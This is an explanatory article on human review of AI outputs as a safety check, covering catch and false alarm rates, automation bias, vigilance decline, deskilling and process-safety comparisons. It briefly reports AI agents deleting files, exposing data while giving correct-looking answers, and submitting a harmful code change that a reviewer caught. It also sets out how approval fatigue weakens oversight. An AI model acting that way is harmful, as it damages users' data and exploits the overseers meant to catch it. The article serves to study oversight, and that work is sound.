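# Human validation of AI outputs as a safety mechanism, and its limits

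## What human validation is and how a check reduces harm

Human validation means that a person, the reviewer, checks what an AI system predicts, writes or proposes to do, and can accept, correct or reject it. The output might be an estimate of the chance that a brain scan shows a bleed, a reply to a customer, a block of code, or a payment the system is about to make. The reviewer might be a radiologist, loan officer, teacher or software maintainer. Reviewers can check some outputs against evidence, but must rely on judgement for others. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), specialists overseeing an AI system that graded student tests had a printed sample solution to check each mark against. Someone checking an AI-drafted letter of condolence has no such reference and must decide whether the tone is right.

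Human oversight is a wider term than human validation. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight in this sense includes retraining a model or redesigning the work around it, while human validation deals with the outputs themselves. "Human in the loop" is an even looser term. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In machine learning, the human may only label training data, which is useful but does not stop wrong outputs from taking effect.

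Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective only if that person can change what the system does or what follows from it, knows enough to recognise the risk and the remedy, is in control of their own actions, and wants to do the job properly. Someone who can only observe fails the first condition, as does an operator whose stop button is broken or whose objections the organisation ignores by default.

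A check reduces harm only if the error leaves a trace that the reviewer can see, and the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. The reviewer also needs the permission, skill and time to act while action can still prevent damage. Gaube and colleagues treat these as preconditions of monitoring and intervention. If any of them is missing, the harm is as large as it would have been without a reviewer.

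### When the check takes place

The strictest form of human validation requires a person to approve an output before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that the AI has flagged before a diagnosis goes to the ward, or a programmer approves a command before an AI agent (a program that carries out many steps on a user's behalf) runs it. An error that the reviewer stops at this point does no damage, but each approval takes the reviewer's time and delays whoever is waiting for the output.

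In live monitoring, the system acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can halt or override it, as the supervisor of a fleet of self-driving vehicles does. This protects people only if the supervisor has enough time between the first sign of trouble and the harm to notice, understand and intervene. *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop*, by Radical Compliance, quotes a passage in which the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind because an operator can still step in before the output takes effect. That reason applies fully to approval, but it applies to live monitoring only when the system is slow enough.

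Checking a sample of outputs after they have been used reduces harm almost entirely through what the organisation does next, such as retraining the system or withdrawing it from a type of case that it handles badly. Suppose a reviewer examines 500 of last month's 10,000 outputs, and 2% of all outputs are wrong. The sample will contain about ten errors, and the other 190 or so will go undetected, having already had their effect. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of checking systemic oversight. It can also reveal problems that aren't visible in any single output, such as a slow decline in accuracy or unequal treatment of two groups.

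Review on appeal begins with a complaint. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international forum of data protection authorities, holds that people should be able to request a timely human review of automated decisions that may significantly affect their rights. People who appeal often have facts that the system lacked. But appeals reveal only the errors that somebody notices and has a reason to contest. For example, an applicant who is wrongly granted a loan will not complain.

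Many organisations combine these forms, and one person may take part in several. For example, a radiologist who overrides a single result can also report that the same mistake keeps happening, which gives the organisation a reason to change the system.

### What a person can add

A human check is valuable when the reviewer contributes something the AI system lacked. Rereading an AI-written summary and finding it plausible adds very little, because the system produced the text to be plausible. Often the reviewer contributes outside information, as when a doctor who has met the patient knows that the "new" shadow on the scan is an old scar. The reviewer may also know what was wanted. Instructions are always incomplete, and an agent told to free up disk space can follow them by deleting the only copy of a project. A reviewer can also bring separate evidence, for instance by reading the contract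 itself instead of judging the AI's account of it. Finally, a reviewer who is answerable for the outcome and has the authority to stop it can refuse an output even when nobody can yet prove it wrong.

Sterz and colleagues report critics' objection that organisations often buy AI systems because they expect them to outperform human experts, and then appoint those same experts to oversee them. The criticism is fair if the reviewer works from the same material as the system and tries to do the task better, but it is much weaker if the reviewer knows something different. A radiologist who is less accurate on average than the software can still catch some of its errors, provided the two make mistakes on different scans.

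Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch an AI agent's errors, because the consequential step may come in the middle of a long run. For example, an agent might silently delete a file or make private data public and still produce an answer that looks correct.

### The false missile alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, the computers of the Soviet early-warning system signalled that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later they signalled several more. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. But the operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors themselves, and it did not confirm a launch. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov,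 reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false. A commission later reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting conditions.

Petrov had separate evidence and background knowledge that the algorithm lacked. He had the visual picture and, by his account in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), word from radar operators that they had registered no missiles, though protocol required the duty officer to go by the computer readouts regardless. He also thought a surprise attack unlikely, expected a real one to involve far more than a handful of missiles, and knew that the warning system was new and had raised false alarms before.

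Petrov's decision did less to prevent a nuclear war than the popular version of the story claims. The alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically, so he could dispute it but could not stop it. Three levels of command stood above the satellite centre, and Soviet procedure called for positive confirmation of an attack, typically nuclear detonations on Soviet soil, before any launch order. Podvig thinks that, on the alarm alone, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command that made a later launch order possible. He concludes that a catastrophic outcome was "extremely unlikely". Almost no documents on such incidents exist, but this reading fits what historians know of Soviet command procedure. It also makes the episode a more useful example, because it shows a good check within a system that did not depend on any single one.

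The check could also have failed. Petrov later put the odds at 50-50, and told the BBC that colleagues with a purely military education would have passed the alarm on as real. A rare count of how a whole group of reviewers behaved comes from the mid-1970s, when a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet rocket forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that all but one recognised the order as a mistake.

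According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, a human reviewer in July 2026 rejected a harmful code change that an AI agent under test had submitted to a public software project. The institute warned that in several such cases, human vigilance rather than a technical barrier provided the narrow margin of safety.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and threshold

Single cases cannot show how much protection a check gives. For that one needs rates, and signal detection theory, which studies how people and instruments pick out a signal from noise, supplies them. A reviewer can go wrong by letting an error through or by rejecting an output that was correct. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the check stops, and the miss rate is the rest. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the check wrongly rejects. (In 1983 the false alarm came from the machine.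 A false alarm by the reviewer would have meant dismissing a real attack.)

Neither rate means much alone. For example, a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests of people who check AI-assisted work should count the true statements they change as well as the errors they find, because scoring only the errors rewards suspicion.

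The two rates are linked because reviewers usually judge by signs of error, such as an odd figure or a missing source, which are more common in wrong outputs but also appear in correct ones. Consciously or not, the reviewer sets a threshold for how much suspicion is enough to reject an output. Lowering it catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs, and raising it does the reverse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, can have the same effect as setting the threshold too high.

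Signal detection theory keeps the threshold apart from the reviewer's underlying ability to tell wrong from right, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains. The measure of ability is written d′:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For a reviewer with a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%, d′ is 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.2. With the same d′, the reviewer could catch 90% of errors by rejecting outputs on weaker suspicion, but the false alarm rate would rise to about 19%. The reviewer could also cut false alarms to 1.5% by requiring strong evidence before rejecting, but would then catch only half the errors. Telling staff to "be more careful" may only change their balance between missed errors and false alarms. To raise d′, an organisation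 has to give them better evidence, more time or more skill.

### The arithmetic of residual error

If 10,000 outputs have an error rate of 2% before review, 200 are wrong and 9,800 are correct. A reviewer with a catch rate of 70% stops 140 of the errors and lets 60 through. The residual error, the share of all outputs that are wrong and still pass the check, is therefore 0.6%. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the reviewer also rejects 490 correct outputs. Only 140 of the 630 rejections, or 22%, are justified.

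Now let the system improve until only 0.1% of its outputs are wrong, while the reviewer stays exactly as good as before.

| Per 10,000 outputs | Error rate 2% | Error rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 140 | 7 |
| Errors that get through | 60 | 3 |
| Residual error | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Correct outputs rejected | 490 | about 500 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 22% | 1.4% |

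The residual error is twenty times lower, entirely because the system is better. The reviewer still reads 10,000 outputs and rejects some 500 correct ones, but now stops seven errors instead of 140. For each error caught, the reviewer now rejects about 71 correct outputs, up from three and a half.

Those rejections can also do harm. Some only cause delay, but in others the reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong one, which adds an error that the residual figure does not include. If the system's error rate is 2%, the check adds as many errors as it removes when the reviewer replaces 29% of the wrongly rejected outputs with wrong ones. If the error rate is 0.1%, the check reaches that point at only 1.4%. A check that removes more errors than it adds can therefore start to add more than it removes as the system improves, even if the reviewer performs the same as before.

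The remedy is to move the threshold as the error rate changes. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. If one counts both costs relative to making the right decision, the rule is to reject when the signs in an output are more typical of wrong outputs than of correct ones by at least this factor:

(share of outputs correct ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

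On the bell-curve model, the reviewer in the example rejects an output once its signs are about 3.4 times as likely to appear in a wrong output as in a correct one. At an error rate of 2%, that threshold is right if a missed error is about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. At 0.1%, a missed error would have to be about 300 times as harmful. That may well be true for a drug dose, but it is not for a product description, where the reviewer should demand much stronger evidence before rejecting or should not be reading every output. Petrov reasoned similarly that even a clear alarm was more likely to be a fault, because real attacks were very rare and faults in the system were not.

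### When two checks multiply

Adding a second reviewer could catch some of the 60 missed errors. Suppose the second reviewer reads everything the first accepted and also has a miss rate of 30%. If the two checks are independent, meaning that their misses do not tend to fall on the same cases, the second reviewer misses 30% of the 60, so 18 errors remain and the combined miss rate is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If both reviewers miss exactly the same errors, the second catches nothing, all 60 remain, and the combined miss rate is still 30%. The combined rate can fall below 9%, in principle to zero, if each check is strong where the other is weak, but without evidence of this, 9% is the best anyone should plan for.

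Two reviewers who work separately may still not be independent, because the same errors can be hard for both. If half of the 200 errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, each still misses 30% overall. Both reviewers will miss about 0.3% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones, or about 15% of the total. About 30 errors then get through, rather than the 18 expected from multiplying the two overall miss rates.

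A second check also adds false alarms. If either reviewer can reject an output, and their false alarms are independent too, the combined false alarm rate rises from 5% to almost 10%, so about 955 correct outputs are rejected in the example with a 2% error rate. Requiring both reviewers to agree before rejecting an output lowers the false alarm rate to 0.25%, but it also lowers the catch rate to 49%, which is worse than one reviewer alone.

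The surest way to make two checks miss different cases is to give them different evidence. Two people who read the same AI-written summary will both miss a fact that the summary leaves out. If one of them reads the source document instead, that person has a chance of finding it. Evaluating the two checks together requires measuring the share of the first check's misses that the second also misses, because this share cannot be calculated from their separate miss rates.

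## Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer's catch rate varies, although the calculations so far used a fixed value. It depends on what the AI suggested, how often the AI is wrong, how long the session has lasted and whether the reviewer still does the task without help. Some of these influences grow stronger as the AI improves, so a catch rate measured at launch may be too optimistic a year later.

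### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias causes two kinds of error among people who work with an automated aid. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka and colleagues measured both in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

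Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the correct reading was on their screen. Yet students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. A reviewer can therefore believe that the AI makes mistakes and still fail to check it.

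Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explain missed errors mainly by where people direct their attention. Complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a machine, appears when other tasks compete with the monitoring. People watching several things give the least attention to the one that seldom needs it, which is sensible until the machine fails. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Reviewers who must check AI outputs on top of a full-time job are therefore likely to become complacent.

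Inattention does not explain every missed error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes people who fail to look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. Putting the evidence on the reviewer's screen will help only with the first problem. In an example from Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), experimenters reminded professional pilots before a simulator flight that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Virtually all of the pilots then shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, and afterwards wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

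Adding a second person did not help in Skitka's next experiment, which compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's messages did not help either, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of a possible six, but had no effect on errors of omission. Unlike a wrong message, silence from the aid gives people nothing to question and no reason to start looking.

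Medical studies have since found the same two errors with AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image, which they were told came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

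| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is roughly a catch rate. Even the very experienced radiologists failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions.

An organisation should not plan with these exact figures. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The figures also compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the gap comes from the help that right suggestions give. But frequent errors gave the readers more chances to become suspicious, so a system that is nearly always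 right might mislead them more easily.

It is still unclear how far experience protects reviewers from AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked something harmless, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. But each of these figures comes from only 30 readings, and the task differed from the one Dratsch and colleagues set.

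Sánchez also describes a study of omission errors in breast screening, in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately filled the test with AI errors, so it doesn't measure how often AI misses cancers in practice. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, with no more false alarms. AI can mislead readers in some cases and still improve screening overall if it finds more cancers than it causes readers to overlook.

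The first sign of automation bias that a manager sees is usually reviewers agreeing with the AI. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether overseers disagree with an AI agent less often over time, or as its work becomes more complex. Fewer disagreements can also mean that the AI has improved, so the organisation also needs to examine cases in which it knows the AI was wrong. In those cases, reviewers' mistakes point to automation bias when they match the AI's. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which trainee doctors read breast images, counted a response as automation bias only if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. Even then, the reviewers need to be compared with people who never saw the suggestion, because some people will make the same mistake unaided.

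### Fading vigilance and rare errors

Automation bias begins with something the AI has suggested or left out, but reviewers also miss errors because they have been watching for a long time and little has happened. During the Second World War, British radar operators watching for submarines missed more signals the longer they watched, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test to study this. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one each second. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteer had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the half-hours that followed.

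The signals in Mackworth's test were about as rare as the errors of a fairly good AI system, appearing in twelve of roughly 1,800 steps. But people reviewing documents or code usually set their own pace, and the material varies, so their catch rate won't necessarily drop after exactly half an hour. A decline within a session is still a realistic concern, and it also appears when programmers supervise AI coding agents for long periods. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly authorise an agent's next step stop paying close attention to what they approve.

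Review times can reveal the problem before an incident. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers spend no more time on complex work than on simple work. Plotting these figures by time into the shift, instead of averaging them over a month, shows whether long sessions are the cause. Shorter reviews alone are weak evidence, because people also get faster as they gain skill.

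Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, even when the reviewers are fresh. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment in which people searched for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

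The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Cancer is rare in that work, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists from the service read the same images in a session where half of the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

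People who almost never find a target give up each search sooner and require stronger evidence before reporting one. In further experiments in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets were rare, searchers raised their threshold for reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects (d′ in signal detection theory) changed little. They missed more targets but also raised fewer false alarms.

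Some of this adjustment is reasonable, since the best threshold does rise when errors become rarer. But reviewers adjust without noticing and without working out how much harm a missed error would do. In Wolfe's experiments, several attempts to persuade people to use a better threshold failed. A bank may want the staff who check payments for fraud to stay suspicious, but seeing almost nothing but genuine payments every day will make them less so.

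For this reason, the earlier table overstated how many errors the reviewer would catch, because it held the catch rate at 70% while the AI's error rate fell from 2% to 0.1%. Suppose the reviewer instead becomes less suspicious, and the catch rate drops to 50% and the false alarm rate to 1.5%. Five of the ten errors in 10,000 outputs will then get through instead of three, and the reviewer will wrongly reject about 150 correct outputs instead of 500.

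Five errors are still far fewer than the 60 that got through before the AI improved. A better AI lets more errors through only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. For a reviewer who starts with a miss rate of 30%, this cannot happen once the AI makes less than 30% as many errors as before, because the miss rate cannot exceed 100%. It can happen after a smaller improvement. For example, if the error rate falls from 2% to 1%, more errors will get through than before if the miss rate climbs above 60%.

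The errors that remain in a better system also tend to be harder to see. Developers and automated tests remove the obvious mistakes first, such as an impossible date or a program that will not run. The remaining errors look more like correct output, which lowers the reviewer's d′, the ability to tell the two apart. Changing the threshold for flagging an error cannot restore it. Each correct output also gives the reviewer another reason to trust the next one, as the first ten mammograms did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

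A manager can easily mistake the rare-target effect for progress, because reviewers reject fewer outputs, whether right or wrong, and complaints about needless rejections stop. Reviewers who have wrongly rejected nothing for weeks may have become very accurate, but more likely they now reject only obvious errors.

### When wrong predictions leave people worse off than no AI

An AI's errors can impair reviewers' judgment as well as waste their time. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which people did much worse with a misleading AI than with none. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten historical cases from intensive care. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's estimate of the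 chance of an emergency, its annotations of relevant data, both, or neither.

Participants rated their concern about each patient, up to a maximum of 10. They performed better if they gave higher ratings to patients who went on to have an emergency and lower ratings to those who did not. Compared with working without AI, they performed 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) gives rounder figures for the same study, with gains of 50% to 60% and a decline of over 100%.

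A loss of more than 100% is possible if performance depends on how well the ratings separate the two groups of patients. As an invented example, suppose that nurses working alone give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and the others a 4, a gap of three points. An improvement of 60% would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A loss of 100% would reduce it to zero, and the ratings would no longer indicate who was in danger. With a loss of 120%, the gap would be minus 0.6, meaning that nurses worried more about the safe patients than about those in danger. Morey and colleagues report this kind of reversal: when the AI misled participants, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and vice versa.

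The result undermines one of the main hopes for human validation, that people and AI will fail on different cases. Nurses working alone easily assessed some patients the algorithm struggled with, but they failed on those patients too once they had seen its wrong predictions. An organisation that measures its staff and its AI separately could therefore expect human review to be an effective check when it adds almost nothing.

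Follow-up analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that the nurses could not reliably tell when the prediction was right, and that the AI changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers do not attribute the missed errors to laziness. The annotations did little to prevent the AI's influence, even when they pointed to data that contradicted the prediction. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had.

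Nearly all the participants were students, and they had only a screen, whereas a nurse on a ward can also look at the patient. The losses also apply to the most misleading predictions. If an AI made only two kinds of prediction, one improving performance by 60% and the other reducing it by 110%, staff would still do better on average as long as fewer than about 35% of predictions were misleading. Morey and colleagues object to such averages because frequent small gains can hide a rare disaster. The objection is decisive for anyone who relies on the reviewer as a safeguard, because a safeguard is needed only when the AI is wrong.

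When an AI's output misleads a reviewer, the typical sign in an incident review is a serious mistake on a case that staff would normally find easy. A quick way to check is to ask a few colleagues to assess the same case without the output. If most of them get it right, the output probably misled the reviewer.

Training in the use of AI does not reliably prevent reviewers from missing errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9%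 for the group with unaltered recommendations. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

Those scores are averages over all six cases. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three flawed cases was about twice the average loss. Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. It also had no group without AI, so unlike the nursing study, it cannot show that bad advice was worse than none.

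Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue in response to the trial that wrong advice can mislead people whether it comes from an AI or a human. An experiment described by Sánchez supports this. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent. Replacing the AI with a human adviser would therefore not remove the problem, which hospitals already have whenever one doctor reads another's diagnosis before forming an opinion. But a mistaken colleague misleads only a few people, while a widely used model can repeat the same mistake to thousands of reviewers, who will then miss errors in the same cases.

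### Deskilling

The experiments described so far lasted hours or days. Over months and years, a reviewer may also lose the ability to do the task, and so to recognise when the AI has done it badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave that operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and someone who rarely handles the process also loses track of its state. The operator then has to step in when conditions are abnormal and the job demands more skill than usual.

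Bainbridge also noted that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they acquired when they ran it by hand. Their successors never had that practice. The same may happen in office work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, asks when a lawyer who spends years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them will lose the ability to notice what a draft leaves out. The question is reasonable, but the article has no measurements of lawyers to answer it.

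The most direct measurement comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the introduction of an AI that points out suspicious growths during the procedure. They included only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

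The study compared two periods and was not a randomised experiment, so the second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed at the centres. The size of the fall is also uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a prompt, in which case they might recover quickly. Sánchez therefore treats the result as an early signal and found no other study that measured such a loss directly.

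In one randomised trial that Sánchez cites, AI assistance raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that always has the AI available might therefore accept some loss of unaided skill. An organisation that relies on the same doctors to notice what the AI overlooks can accept less of that loss, because noticing those errors depends on searching that the doctors may have stopped doing.

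Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer." Supervising an agent gives people fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and build knowledge of the work, all of which supervision requires. People who are new to a task may never acquire these skills. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

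Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of review even weaker. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues have not measured it in a deployed system.

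Critics could reply that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their first point is stronger because it identifies a real difference in the work. Their evidence that the damage has already begun is weaker, since it includes developers' own reports of losing concentration and early brain recordings from people writing essays with AI.

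The studies of harm are small or short, and many are simulations or simple before-and-after comparisons, while large randomised trials support some of the benefits. Sánchez cautions against concluding that the harms are minor, because researchers usually design trials to detect benefits and seldom make them large enough to detect harm. Measuring deskilling would require following the same people for years and repeatedly testing them without the AI, which is expensive and inconvenient.

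Employers can test for deskilling on a small scale, without waiting for researchers, by having staff regularly complete some cases without the AI. A decline in their results over successive rounds is the clearest warning. Outages provide a cruder test. If experienced staff take much longer than they once did when the system is down, or ask to postpone the work until it is back, they have probably lost some of the skill needed to check its outputs.

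## Choosing between a human check and an automated safety system

An automated safety system is a device or program that blocks or corrects a dangerous output without waiting for a person. Examples include a program that refuses payments above a fixed limit and a boiler valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. Such a system doesn't get tired, and it treats the thousandth case the same way as the first. But it stops only the dangers that its designers specified or trained it to recognise, and it can break. Choosing between an automated system and a human check means comparing how often each would fail at the job in question. Engineers who design chemical plants have made this comparison for decades, using numerical estimates for both.

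### What process safety expects of people and machines

Many chemical companies use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a hazard has enough safeguards. The analyst estimates how often the initial fault will occur, then multiplies that frequency by the chance that each safeguard will fail to stop it. Engineers call this chance the probability of failure on demand, and it corresponds to a reviewer's miss rate. A safeguard counts only if it is independent of the initial fault and of the other safeguards.

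By convention, analysts assume that a trained operator will fail to respond correctly to one alarm in ten. Automatic trips, which detect a dangerous condition and shut the process down, must meet a safety integrity level (SIL).

| Safeguard | Probability of failure on demand | Failures per 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's response to an alarm | 0.1 | 100 |
| Automatic trip, SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 100 to 10 |
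| Automatic trip, SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 10 to 1 |
| Automatic trip, SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1 to 0.1 |

*Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) analyzes a vessel that could burst if it overfilled, releasing flammable liquid and killing a worker. The company's target is no more than one such death in a million years. Either a level control failure or an operator mistake during start-up could cause overfilling. The level control fails about 0.1 times a year. An operator makes a mistake in one of every ten start-ups, and there are two start-ups a year, so this happens 0.2 times a year.

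If the level control fails, the high-level alarm fails with it, which leaves only a relief valve with a failure probability of 0.01. A worker is near the vessel 10% of the time, so this cause leads to 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 deaths a year. If the operator makes the mistake, the alarm (0.1), a pressure controller (0.1) and the relief valve (0.01) can each prevent a death, but the operator is certain to be nearby. That gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00002 deaths a year. The total is 0.00012, or one death in about 8,300 years. To meet the target, the company needs another safeguard that fails no more than 0.83% of the time, which means a SIL 2 trip. Another alarm for an operator to answer, which would fail 10% of the time, would leave the risk at twelve times the target.

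The calculation assumes that an operator who has just made a mistake will respond to the alarm as well as anyone else. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) reject that assumption in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, because the fatigue, distraction or faulty instructions behind the first error may still be present. The same problem applies when someone gives an AI agent a careless instruction and then approves its actions. In the example, removing the credit for the alarm lowers the acceptable failure probability of the trip to 0.33%, which is still SIL 2.

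These numbers are rough. Beedle notes that if each control loop failed 0.1 times a year, a site with 200 loops would have a dangerous failure every couple of weeks, which seems more frequent than experience suggests. If the company accepted one death in 100,000 years instead of one in a million years, a SIL 1 trip would be enough. The method is good for showing that a safeguard is ten or a hundred times too weak, but it cannot settle a choice between two similar safeguards.

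### When a person earns the credit

An operator's response qualifies for the figure of 0.1 only under certain conditions. Bridges and colleagues, who are process safety consultants, accept that figure without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and act. The operator must also have explicit instructions, need no help from others, and be able to see whether the action worked. They give no credit for diagnosing a fault that is new to everyone, since people may well solve such a problem but nobody can guarantee it in advance. Stack and Delanoy's *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a Dow Chemical method for judging whether a particular response qualifies for 0.1, but the method does not cover claims of 0.01.

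Many reviews of AI outputs would not meet these conditions. A programmer who approves an agent's commands may spend a few seconds on each and have no written criteria for rejecting one. Working conditions also affect the error rate. The scoring method that Bridges and colleagues use multiplies it by five for a dull task that needs full attention for more than 45 minutes, and by twenty for extreme fatigue.

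Drills can show whether staff respond in time. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three plants, and in every drill the operators took the right action within the time allowed. With no failures in 98 attempts, the true failure rate in such drills is probably below about 3%. But the person running the drill handed the operator a card announcing the alarm, so the drills did not test whether operators would have noticed it.

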